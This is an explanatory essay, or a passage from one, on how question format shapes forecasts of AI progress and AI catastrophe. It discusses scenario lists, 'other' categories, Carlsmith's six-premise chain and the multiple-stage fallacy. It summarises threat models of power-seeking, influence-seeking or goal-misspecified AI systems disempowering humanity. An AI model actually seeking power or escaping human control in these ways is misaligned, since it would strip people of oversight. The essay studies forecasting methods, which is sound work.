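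That survey also showed respondents the average answers of the first panel's experts before they gave their own, which may have mattered as much. The experts' averages were 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid, while the economists' were 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The economists were clearly willing to depart from the earlier figures for slow and rapid, but nobody knows what they would have answered without seeing them.

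### How likely, or how many votes?

The critic later raised a different problem that even a perfect list of scenarios would not have fixed. The report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the institute had asked the experts to forecast what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030. An expected vote share can differ greatly from the probability of an outcome. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

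If p is the probability that progress will be rapid, the share of the panel that someone should expect to choose "rapid" is:

expected share = p × (share if progress is rapid) + (1 − p) × (share if it is not)

Three experts with very different beliefs about AI could therefore give the same answer:

| Probability of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it does not | Expected share |
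|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| 20% | 75% | 10% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

The expert in the top row thinks rapid progress is very unlikely but expects some of her colleagues to see it even if it doesn't happen. The expert in the bottom row thinks it is quite likely but expects the panel to be slow to acknowledge it. The expected share is guaranteed to equal the probability only if the whole panel will recognise rapid progress if it happens and nobody will see it if it doesn't.

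Even the expected share is the right answer only under some scoring rules. The institute scores these forecasts by squared error, which rewards people for giving the probability-weighted average of the shares they think possible. Under absolute error, the expert in the middle row should answer 10%, because she thinks there is an 80% chance that the share will be 10%. Few people are likely to work this out during a long survey.

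Many respondents may have simply given their probability of rapid progress. At least one, a superforecaster, said publicly that he had. The report also mixed up the versions, giving the figure in its main text as the probability of the scenario and in a footnote as the probability that panellists would choose that scenario. The published average probably mixes answers to two or three different questions in unknown proportions.

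The authors asked about votes because the institute wants to find out which forecasters are accurate. In 2030, people may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count how many panellists said it was. One author also argued that a forecast of the panel's view is more useful than the opinion of a stubborn individual who will say "rapid" whatever happens. These are fair reasons to ask for a forecast of the panel's vote, but not to treat it as the forecaster's own probability. A second critic, who had worked through the statistics, suggested asking for both.

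By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report and its online summary to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The authors pointed out that the mistake concerned one of 18 questions and had no large effect on their main findings, and the critics accepted that the rest of the report did not depend on it. But that question was the closest to what the public wanted to know, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the answer as the experts' verdict on the technology leaders' timeline.

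The new wording describes what the institute asked, but it doesn't show what respondents thought they were answering, and the list of scenarios is unchanged. The same confusion also appears in the 2026 survey of economists, which describes its figures in one place as each respondent's probability that the world will end up in a scenario, and in another as judgements about which scenario a panel of experts would pick.

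In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute asked a clearer question: what is the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists? The experts' median answer was 80%. This is still a forecast about the panel, but it is at least a probability, because a majority will either agree by then or not.

### A survey with an "other" option

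Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, did give respondents somewhere to put everything else. In August 2020 they invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to take part, and 75 did. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity had gone extinct or permanently lost most of its potential. They then gave the probability that each of five scenarios, or some other one, was responsible:

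| Scenario | What happens | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world | 10–12.5% |
| Influence-seeking AI | Many systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, push humans aside | 10–12.5% |
| Easily measured goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people gradually lose influence | 10–12.5% |
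| War | AI makes a war between humans far more destructive | 10–12.5% |
| Misuse | People deliberately misuse AI outside such a war | 10–12.5% |
| Other | Anything else | 20% |

Clarke and colleagues published a range for the five named scenarios rather than a figure for each. The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed strongly. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave no more than 10% to at least three of the options. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing answers at random.

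The survey, conducted in 2020 and published in 2021, covered a small group and is weak evidence of what researchers believe now. The named scenarios were those most prominent in earlier discussions, and most had attracted attention only in the previous four years or so. Opinion was already changing, with 69% of respondents saying they had become less worried about the superintelligence scenario since entering the field.

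"Other" had the highest median of all, so these researchers do not seem to have neglected the residual category, although the car experiments suggest they would. Even so, 20% may have been too low. Nobody can calculate what "other" should have received, because no second group saw a longer list.

If the survey had left out "other", a respondent who gave it 20% would have had to divide that 20% among the five named scenarios, raising them by a quarter on average. The results would have looked just as complete. Panellists given the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios were in the same position if they expected something else, except that the wording "best matching" meant they should assign its probability to the closest scenario.

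### Three readings of 20%

The probability a respondent gives to "other" may be a considered judgement. In this survey, some respondents described their other scenarios in comments, so they had something specific in mind. Most of the scenarios they described had no public write-up.

Some of what respondents meant by "other" may have come from the survey's definition of catastrophe. It included futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently short of its potential, which could mean using too little AI as well as too much. A world that abandoned AI and stagnated would count, but it fits none of the five named scenarios, so a respondent who worried about this known danger had to put it under "other".

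The 20% figure for "other" could also reflect the number of options. An equal share among six options is 16.7%, which is close to 20%, and respondents with little confidence in their answers are the most likely to start from equal shares. According to a summary posted under the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, individual researchers did not give every scenario the same probability, so they were not simply dividing probability equally. Equal shares could still have influenced their estimates, especially for "other", about which they had the least to go on. A good test would be to split war and misuse into two options each, which would lower an equal share to 12.5%. The estimate for "other" should then fall if the number of options is responsible, and stay at about 20% if respondents have made a considered judgement.

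The figure for "other" may instead come from subtracting everything else from 100%, whether respondents or readers do the subtraction. A respondent who fills in the named scenarios first and puts the remainder under "other" may never have considered whether the remainder is plausible. Readers who subtract the medians from 100% can be badly wrong, because medians need not add up to 100%. The five named medians add up to at most 62.5%, which would leave at least 37.5% for "other", nearly twice what the median respondent gave it. Similarly, the medians for the three scenarios about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals add up to at most 37.5%, but the median respondent gave the three a total of 50%.

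Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, avoided the subtraction by estimating the unknown directly. In *The Precipice* (2020) he gave his own probabilities of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. His estimates for risks of human origin, and for pandemics that arise naturally but that human activity can make worse, were:

| Source of risk | Estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human goals | 1 in 10 |
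| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human origin | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All of these together | 1 in 6 |

Most surveys have a single "other" category, but Ord's table has two, one for known dangers that he did not list separately and one for dangers that nobody has thought of. Respondents to Clarke and colleagues' survey had to combine the two, and their comments can only have described the known dangers.

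Ord supports the entry for unforeseen risks by arguing that if scientists in 1930 had listed the existential risks of the following hundred years, they would have missed most of the ones in his book. He adds that the discovery of new risks has not slowed since then. This is a reason to expect today's list to be incomplete too, but it does not justify choosing 1 in 30 over 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. Ord offers his numbers only as a guide to the right order of magnitude.

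His table also shows how unreliable a leftover can be even when one careful person makes all the estimates. Without the unforeseen risks, the entries add up to 15.6%. Subtracting that from his total of 1 in 6, or 16.7%, leaves about 1%, less than a third of the 3.3% he gave when he estimated unforeseen risks directly. His estimates are still consistent, because if the risks are independent, they combine to 17.8%, or about 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. Rounding alone can make the subtraction unreliable. Any total between 1 in 5.5 and 1 in 6.5 would also appear as 1 in 6, so the leftover could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 2.5%.

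## Does splitting an argument for AI catastrophe into steps push the estimate down?

The entries in Ord's table, like those in most AI surveys, are alternative routes to catastrophe, any one of which would be enough. Some researchers instead divide a single route into steps that must all happen and multiply the probabilities of the steps. If the other estimates stay the same, adding a route can only raise the total, while adding a step can only lower the product. People who avoid very high and very low probabilities could therefore give very different answers depending on the format.

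### A hundred steps or a hundred routes

Suppose someone never gives more than 99% to anything uncertain. If a catastrophe requires 100 steps, the highest probability she can give it is:

0.99^100 = 0.366, or about 37%

She could not go higher even with overwhelming evidence for every step. Suppose that she also never gives less than 1%, and has to judge 100 independent routes to catastrophe. The lowest probability she can give to at least one of them happening is:

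1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634, or about 63%

Her total would be at least that high even if all 100 routes were absurd. If the routes were mutually exclusive, her minimum of 1% for each would add up to 100%.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in which the steps lead to survival. To survive superintelligent AI for the next hundred years, humanity has to survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might put the chance of surviving that year at 99%. Using 99% for every year implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the hundred years.

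Real arguments have far fewer steps. If an argument has six steps and people never give any step more than 99%, their estimate for the outcome can still be as high as 94%. A tendency to answer near 50% lowers the estimate much more. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, while three give 12.5%.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six steps to estimate the probability that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. He was writing about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion, make plans, and understand how power would help them carry those plans out. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters. Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*,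 gives the medians of their final answers from May 2023. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
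| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith got his overall estimate by multiplying the probabilities he gave to six premises. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he did not change the six probabilities in the report.

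He warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Entering low or high values for every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

Splitting the argument into steps lets readers replace any figure they disagree with. AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, and someone who now considers the first premise certain can change its probability from 65% to 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%. They may also need to change the later figures, since there is less time to learn how to make the systems safe if they arrive earlier.

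The steps also make it easier to see where people disagree. Carlsmith's overall estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, but they gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, twice his 21%. They were more inclined than he was to expect powerful systems that are hard to make safe. They gave the last three premises a combined probability of 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people would stop dangerous systems in time, and partly about whether losing power to them would be so bad. Carlsmith considers the second question largely ethical, and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

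### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, thinks that dividing an event into stages tends to make it look too unlikely. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he criticises a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and concluded that Trump had about a 2% chance of winning. By the time Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two and win, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

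According to Yudkowsky, people judging a late stage don't adjust enough for what the world must be like if the earlier stages have happened. They also tend to choose moderate probabilities, and they may forget that an outcome can happen even if one of the listed stages doesn't. Advice against overconfidence can make this worse. To reach the market's 74%, the last two stages needed probabilities of roughly 90% and 80%, which Yudkowsky points out would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up.

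One wrong forecast is weak evidence about chains in general, especially since Yudkowsky picked it after it had started to fail. A commenter quoted below his post recalls that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project used this method all the time. Other commenters objected to calling the method a fallacy, because the name lets critics dismiss an argument without finding a mistake in it.

Multiplying is not itself a mistake. For any three steps, however closely connected:

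P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Carlsmith and the superforecasters gave conditional probabilities, so in principle their figures already allow for connections between the premises. But it is unclear whether people can work out what they would believe if the earlier premises came true.

An invented example shows how much they may have to change their minds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is dangerous, in which case each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, and a 50% chance that it is safe, in which case each step has a 10% chance. At the outset every step has a 50% chance. But if the first step happens, the world is probably dangerous, and the later steps become much more likely:

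| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Steps 4 to 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the earlier steps | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% each | 1.6% |
| Changes her mind half as much as she should | 50% | 66% | 70% | 70% each | 8% |
| Changes her mind fully | 50% | 82% | 89% | 90% each | 27% |

The person in the middle row uses conditional probabilities, but her answer is still less than a third of the correct one.

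Harms makes a similar point about the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who multiplied the probabilities of five stages to reach a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. The blogger defended the result by saying that he had explicitly assumed the earlier stages when estimating each one. Harms replies that saying this doesn't guarantee he did it well. He also objects that the five stages leave out other routes to disaster, such as deliberate misuse, which the blogger separately put at 8%.

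### Are six steps worse than three?

If people assign moderate probabilities to steps regardless of what the steps claim, splitting an argument into more steps should lower the final estimate. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain about *n* steps will arrive at about 1 in 2^n, which is 1 in 64 for six steps and 1 in 8 for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these, and Soares worries that the format influenced it more than the evidence did.

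Carlsmith anticipated this concern. An appendix to his report reduces the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and their product is again about 5%. This match is not good evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he deliberately made the two sets of figures consistent. He also acknowledged that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

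Soares tried both versions on himself. His quick estimates for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His estimates for the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The longer chain lowered his answer by eight percentage points, as he had predicted before multiplying. He was not a neutral subject, and he was unusually willing to use extreme probabilities, so people who avoid them might show a larger drop.

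In his replies, Carlsmith argues that some claims do depend on several separate things. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it makes sense to consider each part. People asked directly for the overall probability can overlook how much has to happen. He thinks even the simplest case for AI catastrophe needs about three premises: advanced AI arrives, making it safe is difficult, and people fail to make it safe.

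He accepted part of the criticism. He told Soares he was considering a change to the fifth premise, because AI is more likely to take over completely in a world where it has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Raising that premise's probability from 40% to 80% would bring the product to about 10%, close to his later estimate, although he did not say this was why he raised it. He sees less connection between other premises. For instance, it seems to him that whether powerful AI arrives by 2070 has little to do with how hard it is to make safe.

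### The superforecasters' overall estimate

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, about five times the product of their medians. Multiplying medians is as unreliable as adding them, so this gap is not reliable evidence for Yudkowsky, even though it seems to show that people gave a lower answer by steps than they did directly.

This comparison is weak evidence, because in an earlier round of the same project the steps gave the higher figure. In September 2022, before any discussion, 21 superforecasters answered on their own. The product of their median estimates for the steps was 0.9%, while the median of their overall estimates was 0.3%.

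Individual answers avoid the problem with medians, and Carlsmith published them. Of the 21 forecasters, 17 gave a single clear set of numbers. For 13 of these, the overall estimate was the product of their own six probabilities, allowing for rounding, so they had probably calculated it. Three gave a higher overall estimate than their steps implied:

| | Product of the six premises | Overall estimate |
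|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.4% | 15% |
| Forecaster B | 0.007% | 5% |
| Forecaster C | 2.8% | 5% |
| Forecaster D | 16% | 12% |

Three of the four differences are in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, and two are very large. A gap as large as Forecaster B's may also mean that someone misunderstood a question. Most of the group just multiplied the probabilities of the steps, so their figures can't show what they would have estimated without the steps.

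Good Judgment's survey told the forecasters about the suspected bias and asked whether the product of their answers differed much from the probability they would have given directly. This may have prompted some to adjust their overall estimates, which makes it even harder to treat the two figures as independent.

The superforecasters also answered two questions that form a much shorter chain. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it had lost control of the technology. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than ten times the product of the six premises' probabilities. Some of the difference must come from the extra 130 years and from catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. These figures, too, are medians.

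At least one of the reviewers Carlsmith approached before the superforecasters rejected the product of his own answers. Daniel Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he attributed the difference partly to the multiple-stage fallacy.

### Steps to survival

Soares also objects that Carlsmith's format treats catastrophe as requiring six things to happen, so that we survive if any one of them doesn't. Soares thinks it is more accurate to say that survival requires many things to go right and that disaster can happen in many ways. This objection would apply even if everyone handled conditional probabilities perfectly.

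Carlsmith's appendix includes versions of the argument whose premises describe good outcomes, and they give a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replies that this leaves the structure unchanged, because any one of the good outcomes is still enough for safety. With six premises at 50% each, both the original and the reworded argument would give a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe.

He gives the example of a different chain, in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and are competent. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% is being as moderate as before, but now gets a 22.5% chance of survival.

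Carlsmith replies that this depends on whether survival requires all three conditions, which he considers clearly less than certain. For example, researchers might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. If humanity had even a 20% chance of surviving when one or more of the conditions failed, its overall chance would rise from 22.5% to 38%. He acknowledges that the same objection applies to his own six premises by calling their product a lower bound, but he doubts that catastrophes outside those premises make up most of the risk.

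In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) lists many things that have to go right to avoid disaster. For example, a leading developer must have enough time to make its system safe, its managers must be able to tell a real solution from a false one, and the technology must not leak to less careful groups. He puts the chance of disaster within our lifetimes above 90%.

He considers the objection that he is committing the same fallacy in reverse, and agrees that his conditions are connected. A civilisation competent enough to meet one of them is more likely to meet the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He says that however many conditions he adds, his estimate of survival can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence, a probability he considers low. His pessimism therefore rests mainly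 on this judgement about competence, and less on the length of the list.

As one commenter pointed out, the list also relies on an unstated premise that an early AI system acting against humanity would win. Someone who doubts this could expect humanity to survive even if none of the listed conditions is met.

In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a blogger who writes as TFD warns that lists of routes to an outcome can mislead too, because slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes makes the total far too high. Subadditivity has a similar effect when people judge the parts of an event separately. TFD adds that people seldom add up the probabilities. They may just say that something could happen in many ways, which leaves listeners with an exaggerated impression of how likely it is that nobody can check.

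Eli Lifland raises a related concern in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that Carlsmith's framing may have led him, his reviewers and his readers to underestimate the risk. Carlsmith asks whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, but Lifland would rather ask whether it reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that gets to 2070 without a catastrophe, but with dangerous systems still in use, would count as safe only under Carlsmith's question.

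### When the steps and the direct answer differ

Even a reliable gap between the two methods would not show which was wrong. The option-count formula from the research on partition dependence can illustrate this, because it pulls every answer to a yes-or-no question towards 50%. With an invented weight of 0.8 on the evidence, a chain of six equally likely steps gives:

| Correct probability of each step | Correct probability of the outcome | Answer by steps | Answer to a direct question |
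|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 39% | 53% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.31% |

In both rows, splitting the question into steps gives a lower answer than asking it directly. In the first row, the direct answer is almost exactly right and the stepwise answer is too low. In the second, both answers are too high, but the stepwise answer is closer. Yudkowsky's criticism fits the first case, in which every step is likely once the earlier ones have happened. People who think catastrophe needs several unlikely things to happen could use the second case to argue that direct questions exaggerate the risk.

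To find out whether the steps themselves lower estimates, researchers would have to give the six premises to one random group and only the conclusion to another. Good Judgment could not test this because it gave all the forecasters the premises.

The experiments on doctors and traders are the nearest evidence from other fields, but they concern alternative outcomes, which people overrated when they judged them one at a time. If people overrate steps in the same way, chains could produce estimates that are too high. If six steps should each get 50%, their product is 1.6%, but someone who gives each step 60% will get 4.7%. AI Impacts' respondents gave late dates for automating every occupation after considering several jobs one by one, which hints at the opposite effect, though the question's wording may also have contributed.

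## Is the answer from the longer list closer to the truth?

Naming more causes usually raises an estimate, and there are two opposite explanations. One is that people neglect whatever is out of sight, as the mechanics did with the missing branches, so a longer list brings them closer to the truth. The other is that people overrate whatever they are asked to judge, as the Tel Aviv physicians did with all four outcomes for the farmer, so a longer list pushes their estimates too high. Both errors are real, and we can tell which is larger only in cases where the right answer is known.

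### What the probability rules can settle

Suppose a respondent gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 9%, then gives 8% to one caused by misuse and 7% to one with any other AI-related cause. The last two add up to 15%, so at least one of her three answers is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. The longer list's total of 15% is closer to the truth only if the true probability is above 12%, the midpoint between 9% and 15%. Checking that would take a separate estimate of the probability, which her answers don't provide.

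When the options cover every possibility, as the physicians' four outcomes did, a total above 100% at least shows that the answers are too high overall.

Surprisingly, it is possible to improve a set of inconsistent answers without knowing which one is wrong. The method, here called coherence adjustment, changes the answers as little as possible (measured by the sum of the squared changes) until they obey the probability rules. In the example the parts exceed the whole by six points, so each of the three answers moves by two. The whole rises to 11%, and the parts fall to 6% and 5%. The sum of the squared errors then falls whatever happens:

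| What happens | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.0194 | 0.0182 |
| Catastrophe through misuse | 1.6794 | 1.6782 |
| Catastrophe through another cause | 1.6994 | 1.6982 |

Collins, Mandel and colleagues report in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that this holds generally for rules that involve only addition and subtraction. But the gain is small here, and it applies to the three answers taken together. If the true figure is 5%, the estimate for the whole got worse when it moved from 9% to 11%.

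The adjusted figure also depends on the number of parts. If the same 15% had come from five causes at 3% each, the correction would be split across six answers. Each would move by one point, so the whole would end up at 10% instead of 11%, even though nothing about AI had changed. The method weights every answer equally, so the single estimate for the whole moves less when there are more parts.

### Experts who imagined Canada breaking up

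Consultants often recommend imagining many scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, tested the effect of doing this by having experts work through detailed scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005, chapter 7).

Before the exercises, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, they rated every outcome as more likely, and the average total for Canada was 158%, according to *Mind Wide Open*, a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

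The effect was strongest among the people Tetlock had found to be the better forecasters. He calls them foxes because they draw on many ideas and question their own, while hedgehogs apply one big theory to everything. Foxes who specialised in the country concerned inflated their estimates the most. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was larger for scenarios of change than for the status quo, and it grew with the amount of detail.

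Because of the difference between change and the status quo, scaling the total back to 100% doesn't restore the original estimates. Suppose an expert starts with 70% for Canada staying together and 30% for all the ways it might break up. After the exercise she gives 80% and 78%, a total of 158%. Scaled down, these become 51% and 49%, so her estimate for a break-up has risen from 30% to 49%. When Tetlock showed the experts that their totals were impossible, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original forecasts. Foxes tended to keep the proportions they had arrived at during the exercise, which in this example would put a break-up near 49%.

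This is the most direct evidence that a longer list can make experts less accurate, but it is not strong, and LeCompte describes the support as limited. The exercises covered only two countries. Because Canada did not break up, anything that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to appear to reduce accuracy. In 1995 Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for sovereignty. If the vote had gone the other way, the same exercise might have appeared to improve accuracy.

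Imagining scenarios also helped experts remember their own earlier forecasts more accurately when the exercise concerned how things had actually stood in the past. They had less of the usual feeling that they had known the outcome all along. But when they imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to impossible totals.

### Analysts who had all the evidence

The experts on Canada had to rely on their own knowledge. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* shares two authors with an earlier study in which the right answer could be calculated. Fifty British intelligence analysts had to judge which of four tribes, two friendly and two hostile, a detained man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was, how common 12 traits were in each (such as being employed or wearing traditional clothing), and which of those traits the man had. Each analyst gave a probability for each tribe,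 then for "friendly" and for "hostile".

Half the analysts used the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique developed by Richards Heuer, who had told the intelligence community about the mechanics and their fault trees. Analysts using it first list every possible explanation, then rate each piece of evidence against all of them. The other half worked in their own way.

| | Own method | Competing hypotheses |
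|---|---|---|
| Total for the four tribes | 154% | 177% |
| Total for "friendly" and "hostile" | 98% | 95% |
| Average error for each tribe | 21 points | 26 points |

Both groups gave the four tribes an impossible total and the two broad categories a nearly correct one, as support theory predicts. Heuer's technique did not help. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, but they are in the wrong direction for anyone who hopes that a more systematic review of the possibilities will cure the problem. (Both groups judged the same four tribes, so the experiment did not test whether a longer list would have helped.)

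Coherence adjustment cut the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15, a 35% reduction. Simply dividing each answer by the analyst's total left a slightly smaller error of 13 points. Averaging all the analysts' adjusted answers cut the error to 9 points, 61% below the original.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because adjusting random answers generated by the researchers cut their error by about the same proportion, from 33 points to 21. The correct probabilities for the four tribes were roughly 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, so answering 25% for each, ignoring all the evidence, would have given an average error of 13.5 points. The adjustment can correct an inflated total, but it doesn't show how to divide that total among the tribes, and the adjusted estimates were about as accurate as answering 25% for each.

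It also needs a known total. The total for the four tribes was 100%, but a list of AI catastrophes has no fixed total unless it includes "no catastrophe". Dividing a respondent's answers by their sum would correct the total only if she had also estimated the probability of "no catastrophe".

### Listening to the most consistent people

Researchers can also use inconsistencies to decide how much to trust each person's answers. If people who know a subject are more consistent about it, giving more weight to consistent people's answers should improve the group's average. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) is an early study of this idea, and Collins and colleagues reanalysed its data.

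The 58 participants, all students, judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, they might give the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. Giving more weight to people whose answers on a topic were more consistent cut the group's average error by up to 21.4% compared with a plain average. The method has also worked on forecasts. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) used nearly half a million estimates by about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Coherence adjustment was more accurate there when it gave more weight to more credible judges.

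Among the students, consistency was more useful when the four related statements were far apart than when they came together. Somebody who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will give matching answers even if she has forgotten the earlier questions, while somebody who is guessing can match her earlier answers only if she remembers them. Consistency on other topics was much less useful, which fits this explanation, because knowing about the moon landing doesn't help with other topics.

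This explanation gives a reason to doubt that the method would work for AI catastrophe. The method uses consistency to identify people who know the answer, and in this case there may be no such people. Forecasters could still be consistent for other reasons, including false confidence. A student who was certain that Aldrin walked on the moon first was as consistent as one who was certain that Armstrong did.

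The method would also favour low estimates, because it measures inconsistency in percentage points. Suppose a sceptic gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.1%, then gives 0.1% to each of five exclusive causes that together cover it. The causes add up to five times her original estimate, but the gap is only 0.4 points. If a worried respondent gives 20% to the catastrophe and a total of 30% to the causes, the total is only 1.5 times the original estimate, but the gap is ten points. Under one of the weighting formulas that Collins and colleagues tested, at a middling setting, the worried respondent's answers would count about two thirds as much as the sceptic's. This would lower the published average for a reason unrelated to who knew more.

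### When a longer list helps

A simple model shows what decides between the two views. Let U be the true probability of the causes that the short question leaves out, and f the fraction of it that respondents overlook. Their answer to the short question is then too low by f × U. If the longer list names n causes and people overrate each by an average of e, their total is too high by n × e. The longer list is more accurate when:

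n × e < f × U

The model leaves out other errors, such as the tendency to overestimate the probability even when answering a single question. In this model, a longer list is more likely to bring the estimate closer to the truth if the causes missing from the shorter list account for much of the true probability and the respondent hadn't already thought of them. It is more likely to make the estimate worse if it has many entries and people greatly overestimate the probability of each one.

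How much people overrate an entry on a list depends partly on how probable it is. In Costello and Watts's noise theory, someone who misreads 5% of cases will overrate an event with a 40% chance by one percentage point and an event with almost no chance by nearly five. A list of very unlikely causes therefore inflates the total most.

Suppose a new clerk at a shipping company has to judge the chance that a voyage will be more than a day late. According to the company's records, the chance is 40%, with 14 points from storms, 10 from engine faults, 14 from crowded ports and 2 from everything else. When asked about delays in general, she thinks only of storms and engine faults, judges them correctly, and adds 4 points for the rest. Her answer is 28%, which is 12 points too low. If the question lists all four categories and she overrates each by 2 points, her total is 48%, which is 8 points too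 high but closer to the truth than her first answer.

Suppose a museum curator has looked after the same painting for 20 years. When asked directly, she correctly puts the chance that it will be destroyed in the coming year at 0.1%. Her insurer then asks her to fill in a form with the chance of each of eight causes, from fire to a burst pipe. She already knew about all eight, but she is uneasy writing anything below 0.5%, so she writes 0.5% for each. Her total is 4%, forty times the correct figure.

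AI catastrophe could resemble either case, and which one it resembles depends partly on the size of the risk, which is the figure in dispute. If the true risk is 15% and much of it comes from causes people seldom think about, a longer list should help, as it helped the clerk. If the true risk is 0.1%, a list of 24 headings could easily add more error than it removes. Someone who is already worried will therefore tend to trust the longer list, while a sceptic will tend to trust the single question, and both can be reasoning soundly.

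It is easier to find out who is answering. A machine-learning researcher who has given the subject little thought is more like the clerk, since half the list may be new to her. A specialist who has spent years on AI risk is more like the curator. The same questionnaire could therefore move the researcher's estimate closer to the truth and the specialist's further from it. Tetlock's results are a reason for particular caution about specialists, because his foxes knew their country well and made the largest errors.

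### Questions about AI that have answers

Nobody can score a forecast of AI catastrophe, but many other forecasts about AI can be scored within a year. AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, runs a yearly survey that collects such forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the 2025 results, in which 421 people answered 11 questions. They forecast five test scores for AI systems, whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of four kinds of risk, how much revenue three AI companies would have, and how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem.

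Surveys like this could randomly assign people to see a shorter or longer list. One group could forecast the three companies' combined revenue, while another forecast each company's revenue for the researchers to add up. Likewise, one group could give the chance that OpenAI would raise at least one of the four ratings, while another answered the same question with the four kinds of risk named. At the end of the year, the researchers could see which group's answers were closer to what happened.

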